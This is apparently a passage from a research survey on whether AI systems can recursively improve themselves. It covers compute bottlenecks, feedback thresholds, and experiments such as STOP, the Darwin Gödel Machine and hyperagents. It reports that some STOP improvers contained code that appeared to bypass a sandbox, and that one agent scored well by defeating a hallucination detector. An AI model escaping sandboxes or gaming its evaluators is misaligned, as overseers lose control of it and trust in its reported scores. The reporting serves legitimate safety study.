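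They also tried a model in which the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments, measured as research computing divided by the computing used to train the firm's models. Each experiment therefore takes more computing as the firm's models get bigger. The estimate for σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra research effort is useless without extra experiments.

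An invented example shows how the same history can support both conclusions. Over several years, a laboratory's staff stays the same size, pay doubles, the price of one operation falls to a tenth, and research computing grows 1,000-fold. Pay has risen 20-fold relative to the price of computing, and computing per researcher has risen 1,000-fold, so σ = ln 1,000 ÷ ln 20, or about 2.3. But suppose the laboratory's biggest training run has also grown 1,000-fold. The laboratory can then afford as many experiments of that size as before. If computing is counted in these experiments rather than in operations, σ is zero, because each experiment costs 100 times as much while pay has only doubled, yet the laboratory hasn't replaced any experiments with researchers.

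There is some evidence for the second model. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the estimate enormously, which shouldn't have happened if the raw amount of computing were the right input. But pay, chip prices and the size of training runs all followed strong trends over the decade, so their effects are hard to separate with only 27 observations.

The data on research computing is also weak. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm and year. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of frontier experiments never changed, which is a serious problem for a model that uses this number as an input. The last section gave an estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. That implies a very different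 ratio, although the two sources may define research and training differently.

The first estimate is also unstable. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating computing prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main result, but 0.89 falls below the threshold that matters most. The second estimate stays between −0.77 and 0.13 in all of their checks, though every check shares the basic problem with the ratio.

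The choice between the two models depends largely on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of the size, it can do a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage does not change σ or the conditions for explosive growth. It would matter if AI systems got steadily better at such predictions, because the number of useful experiments could then rise without more chips.

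### How high the ceiling might be

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that fixed hardware need not stop recursive self-improvement. The paper uses a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model reaches infinity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows less than twofold.

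Progress accelerates if r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, is above 1. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. But this estimate is based on a period when researchers also had more computing power every year, so it probably counts some gains from hardware as gains from research.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* tries to correct for this. It raises the 1.4 to about 4 to account for benefits the original figure leaves out, such as more capable models and better prompting. It then lowers the estimate to 1.2, because experiment compute and the scale of hardware would stop growing and the easiest gains would be gone. Each adjustment is partly a guess. The paper uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with about 58% of the probability above 1.

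The scenario begins when 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace every human researcher. The paper estimates that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. It puts the probability that software improvements alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and the probability that they would compress more than ten years into one at about 20%. The calculation assumes that σ is exactly 1, so the 60% does not account for a possible hard ceiling.

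Researchers at Epoch AI argue that there is likely a ceiling on how far research effort can make up for limited computing power. In a passage that appears in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they point out that inputs to production are often hard to substitute for each other. Their example is labour and capital in American manufacturing, which have an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7. They think a σ this low would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. If research effort and computing power are weighted equally, a σ of 0.7 means that unlimited research effort could make progress only about five times as fast as it is now.

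Forethought replies that manufacturing estimates are of little use for a thousandfold change, because they come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. The formula supports this. With equal weights and fixed computing, doubling the research effort raises F to 1.33 at σ = 0.5, 1.41 at σ = 1 and 1.46 at σ = 2. Those results would be very hard to tell apart in messy data, but when effort rises 1,000-fold, the same values of σ give 2, 32 and 266.

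Manufacturing estimates also account for the number of workers but not for how much better they could become. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. Over longer periods, firms also find new ways to work with whatever they have plenty of. A laboratory with abundant research effort might concentrate on agent harnesses, or on experiments that a smart enough researcher can do at a small scale, instead of compute-intensive ideas.

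One reply is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips, so the number of experiments can grow even if the supply of chips does not. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count. Forethought responds that the world's capacity to run such experiments has shrunk over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI computing power, and yet algorithms kept improving. That is hard to explain if σ is about zero.

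Forethought considers a σ between about 0.83 and 1 most likely. It puts the chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year, without more hardware, at 10% to 40%. Any σ below 1 implies a ceiling on the speed of progress, so the two sides mainly disagree about how high it is. At 0.83, progress could become up to 32 times as fast, which would be extraordinary but not an explosion in the mathematical sense. Forethought also suggests that a σ of 0.83 would make little difference in the early stages. This seems too optimistic, because with 1,000 times the effort, F is 10 at σ = 0.83 and 32 at σ = 1.

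These models also treat progress as continuous, but each new system takes time to build, as the last section explained. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capabilities can't become infinite by a finite date unless the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. If every generation takes at least three months, there can be at most four a year, however good each one is. Growth can still be faster than exponential under that limit.

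### Gains that appear only at scale

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually infer it from the improvement in AI systems that greater training compute doesn't explain. This works if capability depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T through their product, A × T, so that doubling either has the same effect. But some algorithms greatly outperform their predecessors in large models and barely do so in small ones.

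Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and co-authors, who found that algorithms for pretraining (the first and longest stage of training a language model) improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, or about 8-fold and 98-fold over five years. If so, some of the progress that people credit to better ideas also depended on larger training runs.

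Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of computing power. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 has no effect. Doubling T to 200 then quadruples capability to 40,000, because the added computing power also lets more of the algorithmic improvement take effect. In this case, even a perfect automated researcher would soon run out of useful improvements and have to wait for more chips.

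This also weakens Forethought's argument about near-frontier experiments. Algorithms may have kept improving despite fewer of those experiments partly because each increase in scale made new gains available. That source of progress would disappear if hardware stopped growing.

However, researchers may have found algorithms that work at large scale because the money was in large-scale training. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system that had to improve on fixed hardware might look instead for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

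*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes a correction for scale. Efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months by one estimate, but every 16 months by a method that holds performance fixed. The paper therefore multiplies r by 9/16, reducing it from 3 to 1.7. A correction about twice as strong, with nothing else changed, would have put the paper's final estimate of r below 1.

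### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026, avoid needing to know σ by looking at how much a small improvement in AI speeds up the next one. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score.

Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends on two more quantities. Let u be the proportional increase in research effort, including experiments, from one extra ECI point. Let v be the number of ECI points gained when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 (when efficiency is multiplied by about 2.7).

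Suppose that algorithmic efficiency A rises by 1%. Past progress affects new progress directly, which changes the rate of improvement dA/dt by φ%. The better algorithms also make AI more capable, which raises research effort by u × v percent and the rate of improvement by a further λ × u × v percent. The percentage growth rate is dA/dt divided by A, and A itself has gone up by 1%, so the growth rate rises only if the two effects add up to more than 1%:

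φ + λuv > 1

If φ is below 1, this is the same as

(λ ÷ (1−φ)) × u × v > 1

Whitfill and Wu's three conditions are special cases. In their model, u × v eventually becomes 0 when σ is below 1, 1−γ when σ is 1, and 1 when σ is above 1. A shortage of computing power therefore appears here as a fall in u, which laboratories could in principle monitor.

The first factor, λ ÷ (1−φ), is the return to research. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling every year, so the return is 1. They estimate v at about 6.5 from the historical relationship between training compute and ECI scores. The condition then becomes u > 1/6.5, so each ECI point must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

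A doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth about 4.5 ECI points, and a gain of that size has to double research effort for growth to keep up. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 2026 Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain is about 9% per point. By this estimate, AI progress was not yet self-sustaining, but it would be if the feedback were about 1.7 times as strong.

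The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. Also, making staff four times as productive doesn't quadruple research effort when much of the work is experiments. With equal weights and σ = 1, research effort would only double, and the 9% would fall to about 4%.

The 15% is also uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table shows how the threshold changes with the two growth rates. The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate for all kinds of algorithmic progress combined, and the fivefold growth in inputs is invented.

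| Algorithmic efficiency per year | Research inputs per year | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |

With tenfold progress, a value of 9% would already be above the threshold. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than before but progress isn't, the threshold is higher than 15%.

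The 9% is also an average over the whole period, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. In METR's October assessment, mentioned in the first section, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated their own productivity gain at around 12 times. Taken literally, a rise from 4 times to 12 times would exceed the 15% threshold if the newer model were less than about 7 points better. The two figures come from different informal surveys, so the comparison only suggests how quickly the answer could change.

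### How far away that is

The futurist Ramez Naam, in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, much more than the factor of 1.7. The two estimates are closer if AI helps researchers less than Anthropic's staff believe. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Replacing the fourfold gain with those numbers gives about 2% to 4% per ECI point, and the loop would then have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

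Naam relies heavily on OpenAI's records of real research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. They could handle tasks of about 15 minutes with an 80% success rate, and they did no better in July than on average over the first seven months of the year. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that a model of that period could handle tasks of about four hours. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks imply. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but not in a runaway process unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough.

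Newer data has weakened part of this argument. In OpenAI's follow-up report, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished on their own doubled between March and October. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later post on the same blog, lists the absence of any visible acceleration among Naam's main arguments. METR has since found such an acceleration at Anthropic. But faster growth doesn't necessarily sustain itself. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a laboratory can also buy more computing for experiments and for running agents. Any part of the acceleration that depended on those purchases would fade if they stopped growing.

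The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work the same post summarises, conclude from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because ideas also got harder to find in the example with φ = 0.75, and progress still accelerated when σ was 1 or more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as it has at mathematics, where models went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. He argues that much of AI research also consists of persistently trying known techniques, which suits AI.

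Some direct evidence so far suggests that this kind of persistence stops producing gains. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' weak research judgement may be part of the reason, in which case better models would help where running more agents doesn't.

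A self-sustaining acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system in which AI can improve only one of two parts. By Amdahl's law, if the two parts initially use equal resources, improving one can at most double the system's efficiency. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other part.

Better data on σ would help with most of these disagreements. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare the results. They suggest using AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. Using AI agents would also let a laboratory increase a team's labour 100-fold, which would be hard to do with people. If labour and compute had equal weights and compute stayed fixed, that increase would raise the effective research input about 2-fold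 at σ = 0.5, 10-fold at σ = 1 and 30-fold at σ = 2. Even a noisy experiment could probably distinguish between these outcomes, provided the agents were good enough to count as researchers.

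## How the system's own abilities limit what it can improve

More research effort speeds up progress only if the agents can find changes that improve the system, however many agents there are. In the last section's models, ability rises smoothly, but below a certain level of skill the cycle produces no improvement or makes the system worse.

### The threshold

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1966 that a rapid evolution would begin once programs had "a genuine capacity for self-improvement". He added that it was hard to say how close that threshold was. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) quotes the passage.

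To make a useful change, a system has to find something worth changing, write a change that works, and judge whether the result is better. A rough condition for the cycle to gain anything on average is

p × a × g > (1 − p) × b × h

- p is the share of candidates that are real improvements.
- a is the share of good candidates that the gate accepts, and b is the share of bad ones.
- g is the average gain from a good candidate, and h is the average loss from a bad one.

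Suppose good changes gain 2 points, bad ones lose 2 points, and the evaluator accepts 80% of the good ones. If 10% of candidates are good, the system improves on average as long as the evaluator accepts fewer than about 9% of the bad ones. If only 1% are good, that limit falls to about 0.8%. A system that rarely proposes good changes therefore needs a very strict evaluator.

The 100-task test from the first section, with its standard error of 7 points, is not nearly strict enough. A gate that keeps whichever version scores higher would accept about 61% of 2-point gains and 39% of 2-point losses, so at least 39% of the candidates would have to be gains to keep the system from getting worse on average.

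### The Self-Taught Optimizer

STOP was an early test of whether a language model could pass this threshold. It works on a program called an improver, which takes some code, a function that scores the code, and access to a language model. The first improver, which Zelikman and colleagues wrote by hand, asks the model for several better versions of the code, scores them and returns the best. Because the improver is also code, it can work on itself:

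I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

Here I(t) is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is an improver's score, the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks. The model never changes, so STOP improves only the harness.

The task in the main experiment was to find a hidden pattern in strings of 10 bits. Each string has a label that depends on whether the number of ones in certain unknown positions is odd or even, and some labels are wrong. Average accuracy on new instances of the task rose over the rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced a gain of at least 3%.

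GPT-3.5 mostly proposed reasonable methods, such as genetic algorithms and local search, but its code was often too simple or wrong. Some of its changes replaced random strings in the code, which did little harm to a short solution but damaged the longer improver. In other runs the new improver returned its input unchanged, so progress stopped. STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a damaged improver also produces the next change. Mixtral's accuracy fell more slowly, partly because many of its changes were harmless, such as better documentation.

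GPT-3.5 had started ahead, scoring 65% with the hand-written improver against 61% for GPT-4, whose more complex solutions often ran out of time. The starting score was therefore a poor predictor of which model could improve the improver.

The gains with GPT-4 also carried over to other tasks. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers after four rounds and tested it unchanged on five new problems, where it beat the original improver every time. On 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about satisfying many logical conditions at once, the score rose from 21% to 75%. The gain was much smaller on a version of the quadratic assignment problem, which involves placing facilities at locations, where the score rose from 20.6% to 22.1%. All five were small algorithmic problems that a program could score quickly.

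The more skilled model, GPT-4, also made unwanted changes more often. In 10,000 attempts per model, 0.42% of GPT-4's improvers and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's contained code that appeared to bypass a sandbox, which restricts what the program may do.

### Getting better at improving

Getting better at a task helps an agent change itself only where the skills for the two overlap, as they do in coding. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that rewrites its own code and keeps the working versions in an archive, relied on this overlap. It also used a fixed, human-written procedure to decide what to change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is one program that combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including its own code. The language model, the tests and the rule for picking a version from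 the archive stay fixed in the main experiments.

One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Another was to write reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised by writing functions to make the robot walk, and in the final test they had to make it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores from five runs of 100 rounds each.

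| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates the improvement, because the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format. Much of the gain could come from correcting the format, since a version from one run that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time. The difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, but the hyperagents reached that level without anyone adapting the procedure for them.

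Hyperagents showed no clear benefit in coding, where the original procedure already worked. Their scores on the full benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, compared with 0.142 to 0.307 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

To test whether the system had become better at making improvements, Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from these runs to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to produce better task agents. The best agents rose from 0.0 to a median accuracy of 0.630. With the original meta agent, the median stayed at 0.0. Moving only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, while moving only the task agent gave 0.100. The gain therefore came mostly from the transferred procedure for making changes.

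That procedure had become more systematic. The meta agents had written code to record the scores of earlier versions, keep notes on which changes had worked, and detect when a reviewer was accepting almost everything.

The advantage seems to have been mainly a faster start. When the meta agent could keep changing, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 after 200 rounds and new ones reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. The starting score of zero again reflected a formatting failure. A more informative test started with ProofAutoGrader, an existing grading program, whose accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601.

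In another experiment, the hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing which archived version to change next. They averaged 0.491 across the paper and robot tasks, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the hand-written rule, but these differences were not significant. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Whether failures guide the changes

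Agents of this kind usually look at a failure before they propose a change. If they understand what went wrong, their changes should fix that failure more often than their other failures. Rong He (2026) checked this in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, using the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which randomly picks the failure to examine.

Of 145 changes, 12 (8.3%) repaired the failure that had prompted them. About 16 would have done so by chance if the choice of failure had no effect on what was repaired. The repair rate for other failures was 11.6%, and the gap is small enough to be noise. The test would probably have detected a real advantage of 8 percentage points or more for the failure that prompted the change.

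The proposals were often generic. In one run, three different failures all led to the same proposal, a tool that edits a range of lines instead of rewriting the whole file. That could be a good change. The system's instructions asked for general improvements, and this test would show no effect from a change that helped equally with every failure.

The average change the system made to itself wasn't very good. Out of 58 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, a typical change repaired about 7 and broke about 6. The system still reached a score of 50%, and selection could explain this. A simulation of the run used changes that were as likely to hurt as to help, and applied the system's own rules for choosing which versions to build on. The median best score was 51%. Selection among undirected changes would therefore have been enough, although the simulation can't show that this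 is what happened.

Self-editing had one clear advantage, a higher rate of working agents. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when the current agent edited itself, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing. Better agents made fewer broken candidates, but there was no sign that their working candidates were larger improvements.

The logs come from older models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In He's separate experiments, small open models revised their own written instructions after seeing a question they had failed and its correct answer. Here the failure did guide the change. With its revised instructions, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, got the failed question right 52% of the time and its other failed questions right 27% of the time. But its overall score fell by 19 points on average, because it now got 31% of the questions it had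 previously answered correctly wrong. More than half of these new errors came from the answer's format or length, often after the model had rewritten the line of instructions that controlled both.

A second study prevented the model from editing that line, and the losses shrank to a point or less, but the original instructions still didn't improve. The model made clear gains when many failures had a single cause that it could edit. After He planted a false rule that arithmetic results should be rounded to the nearest ten, eight rounds of revision raised accuracy by 13 to 15 points, in each case by removing the rule.

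A model can fail to identify even an obvious cause of its errors. Another planted rule required counts to be written as words, so the model answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". In 6 of 12 cases, the model attributed the error to not following the rule, when following the rule had caused it. None of the 12 revisions fixed the fault.

### Research without a score

All of these systems had an evaluator that could score each attempt. Much of AI research has no such test, so someone has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research using a method they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning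 conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate computing for experiments.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the engineering went well. The agents rented and repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Humans stepped in only to help with one software bug, extend a deadline and ask for clearer writing. In a survey beforehand, most of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

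The authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but problems began when an idea failed. One agent had to find a way to detect when new tabular data differs from a model's usual data. Within 14 hours it had tried six approaches and rejected them all, using small or artificial tests. With 110 hours left, it stopped looking for a method and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work, which one of the original authors called a "huge leap".

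More computing power would probably not have helped, since both agents used less than half of their model budget. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given the same data question in OpenAI's own harness, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. The resulting paper still had no new contribution.

Kirgis and colleagues also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the harness after two trial runs, which is a self-improvement task. Fable 5 made the familiar mistake of basing broad changes on single examples, and none of the changes seemed to address the main problems.

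Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. The tests also predate GPT-6.2 Astra, whose High rating for AI self-improvement is based on narrower tasks and doesn't show whether it has overcome this weakness.

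### Generating and verifying

A system can often recognise a good answer more easily than it can produce one. A system that learns from its own judgement depends on this difference, which is called the generation–verification gap. Song and colleagues relate self-improvement to this gap.

Suppose a model produces many answers and keeps only those it judges to be right. It accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. Then

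odds of being right after selection = odds before × (a ÷ b)

If 30% of a model's answers are right, and it accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, then 79% of the answers it keeps are right. If it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, only 30% of the kept answers are right, however many it generates. Training on them would then only teach the model to do what it already does.

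If the model kept accepting the same shares of right and wrong answers (a and b), a second round would raise the proportion of kept answers that are right from 79% to 97%. But the wrong answers that survive are the ones the model can't detect, so b tends to rise. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are right, 60 are wrong in ways the model always detects, and 10 are wrong in ways it never detects. After one round, 30 of the 40 kept answers are right, or 75%. If the model learns to produce that mix, it will accept everything in the next round and stay at 75%. To improve further, it needs a better judge, such as a person, a new model or a test that doesn't depend on its own judgement.

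Programs that time code or check answers provide such a test, which helps explain why AI systems have made large gains in speeding up code. The test still has to measure the right thing. A flaw in an early version of STOP's scoring code let a solution with the wrong output format score over 1,000% accuracy.

In the shadow evaluations, the model seemed better at judging research than at doing it, a gap that could be useful. The agents could request reviews from another copy of the model, and over many rounds of revision those reviews never recommended acceptance. They also raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

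The agents also failed to use the criticism. The reviews listed serious flaws, such as hand-picked test data, alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A good judge can pick the best of several attempts, but if all of them are bad, the system also has to work out what to do differently.

### Yampolskiy's theoretical limits

Roman Yampolskiy's paper *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) collects arguments about where self-improvement must stop. Some concern the physical limits of computing, which today's chips are far from reaching. Others concern limits on what a system can prove about its successor, but these don't constrain the systems described here, which test their changes instead of proving anything about them.

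Yampolskiy also points out that greater intelligence eventually stops helping with some problems. Once a program plays checkers perfectly, a smarter one can't play better. Other problems have no general solution, and many more probably have no fast method that always finds the exact answer. 3-SAT probably has no such method, but STOP's score on it still rose from 21% to 75%. A system can improve a lot on the cases it actually meets even if it can't solve the hardest ones quickly and exactly.

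The checkers argument matters more for evaluators, because once a system has solved every task in a test set, the test can no longer show whether a change helps. The hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues suggest the fixed tasks and scoring may be why.

Yampolskiy also presents an argument from the computer scientist Matt Mahoney that a program gains very little information by rewriting itself with no outside input and no randomness. Anyone who has the first version can reproduce the millionth by running the first and stopping at the right point. The millionth version therefore contains at most about 20 bits more information than the first, which is the number of bits needed to write the number one million.

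This limit is less restrictive than it sounds, because a program can become much faster or more useful without containing much more information. For example, the rules of chess already determine perfect play, even though it is hard to work out. The argument also doesn't apply to a system that receives test results. A test with 100 pass-or-fail tasks can supply up to 100 bits of information per candidate. In practice, the benefit depends on whether the results are informative and whether the system can learn from them.

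Yampolskiy also considers Yudkowsky's suggestion that each further investment of intelligence may bring a smaller return. There is some evidence for this in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, where the average effect of a change fell by about 2 points every 10 generations, according to He. But returns can fall either because few improvements remain or because the system can't find them. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, described in the last section, human contributors kept finding improvements after the agents had nearly stopped, so the limit in that case was the agents' ability.

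## How a self-modification can damage the system

If the gate rejects a harmful candidate, the system loses only the resources used in the trial, but if the gate accepts it, the next change starts from a damaged system. The last section counted such losses in points on a single score, but some damage doesn't affect that score, and some of it affects the parts the system needs to repair itself.

Software stability here means that a system keeps its old abilities, its ability to make further changes, and its intended behaviour across many changes. For old abilities, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, give a condition that amounts to this:

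score of H(n) on task type j ≥ score of H(j) on task type j

H(j) is the harness just after it adapted to task type j, and H(n) is any later harness. In practice the condition needs some tolerance, because a score can drop a few points by chance.

### Losses outside the test

Zhao and colleagues had two existing methods rewrite a small coding agent's harness, first for one type of software task and then for another, while the language model stayed the same. With Meta-Harness, the agent scored 94% on a sample of bug repairs from SWE-bench. After five more rounds on FeatureBench, where the agent has to add new features, its bug-repair score fell to 32%. With Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), the score fell from 96% to zero after the agent had adapted to writing tests.

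The score was zero because the harness had gained a check that rejected any answer that changed files other than test files. The check suited test-writing tasks, where a correct answer contains only test files, but repairing a bug means changing other files. When Zhao and colleagues added only this check to the best bug-repair harness, its score also went from 96% to zero. Checks and reminders made for the new task type were involved in 87% of the failures on tasks that the agent had solved before.

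The samples had only 30 to 50 tasks each, and the methods picked their best harness on the same tasks they had learned from. The peaks of 94% and 96% may therefore be somewhat too high, but that can't explain a fall to zero.

A rising average can also hide regressions. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent's edit to itself raised the share of unseen tasks it completed from 41.6% to 45.2%. When attempts before and after the edit were paired by task and random seed, 15.5% of pairs changed from failure to success and 11.9% changed from success to failure. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but the losses were more than three times the net gain of 3.6 points.

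Agents are bad at predicting which existing abilities a change will break. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) had the editing model name the tasks that each change would fix and those it might break. The model predicted 51.4% of the fixes but only 11.1% of the regressions; random guessing would have found 5.4% of the regressions. A gate, the check that decides whether to accept a change, therefore has to test old abilities directly. In one setting, the statistical gate in *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cut the regression rate from 36.5% to zero.

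### Damage to the tools for the next change

A change can also break the tools the agent needs for repairs, as with the file-corrupting editor in the first section. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by adding a new agent to its archive only if the agent runs and can still edit code. This check is often needed, since about half of the system's self-edits on SWE-bench produced no working agent.

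Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) recorded such a collapse and the recovery from it in *SEAGym*. They had AHE improve an agent over five passes through 80 tasks. The original agent solved 34. After the fourth pass it solved only 6, because a change had broken the code that builds messages for the language model, and almost every task needs that code. The fifth pass repaired it, and the final agent solved 43 tasks, gaining 13 and losing 4 compared with the original. Comparing only the first and last versions would not have shown the collapse.

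In AHE, a separate agent makes the edits, which probably helped with the recovery. If the broken agent had needed to repair itself, it might have been unable to. Even a separate editor didn't guarantee recovery. In another AHE run, which used only exam-style questions, the agent solved 47% of unseen tasks after the third pass but none by the end.

### Higher scores without real gains

A candidate can score higher on the evaluator without improving at anything else. Choosing the highest scorer can be enough to produce this effect. Suppose ten candidates would each solve half of all possible tasks, and each takes a different random test of 100 tasks. The best score will be about 58% on average, although no candidate is better than the others.

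Zheng and colleagues found a gap of this kind with TF-GRPO, a method that learns from groups of attempts. Its best version gained 17.1 points on the tasks used to select it but only 3.6 points on similar unseen tasks, and it lost 2.5 points on tasks from other subjects. The last two changes each equal a difference of just two tasks, so performance outside the selection set did not clearly change.

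An agent can also exploit a weakness in the evaluator. In a side experiment, one Darwin Gödel Machine agent scored well by defeating the hallucination detector instead of fixing the hallucination problem. A gate that relies on the score would select such an agent over one that had legitimately fixed only part of the problem.

Other gains were real. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a separate coding benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The improvement also held with a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

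### Drift in safety behaviour

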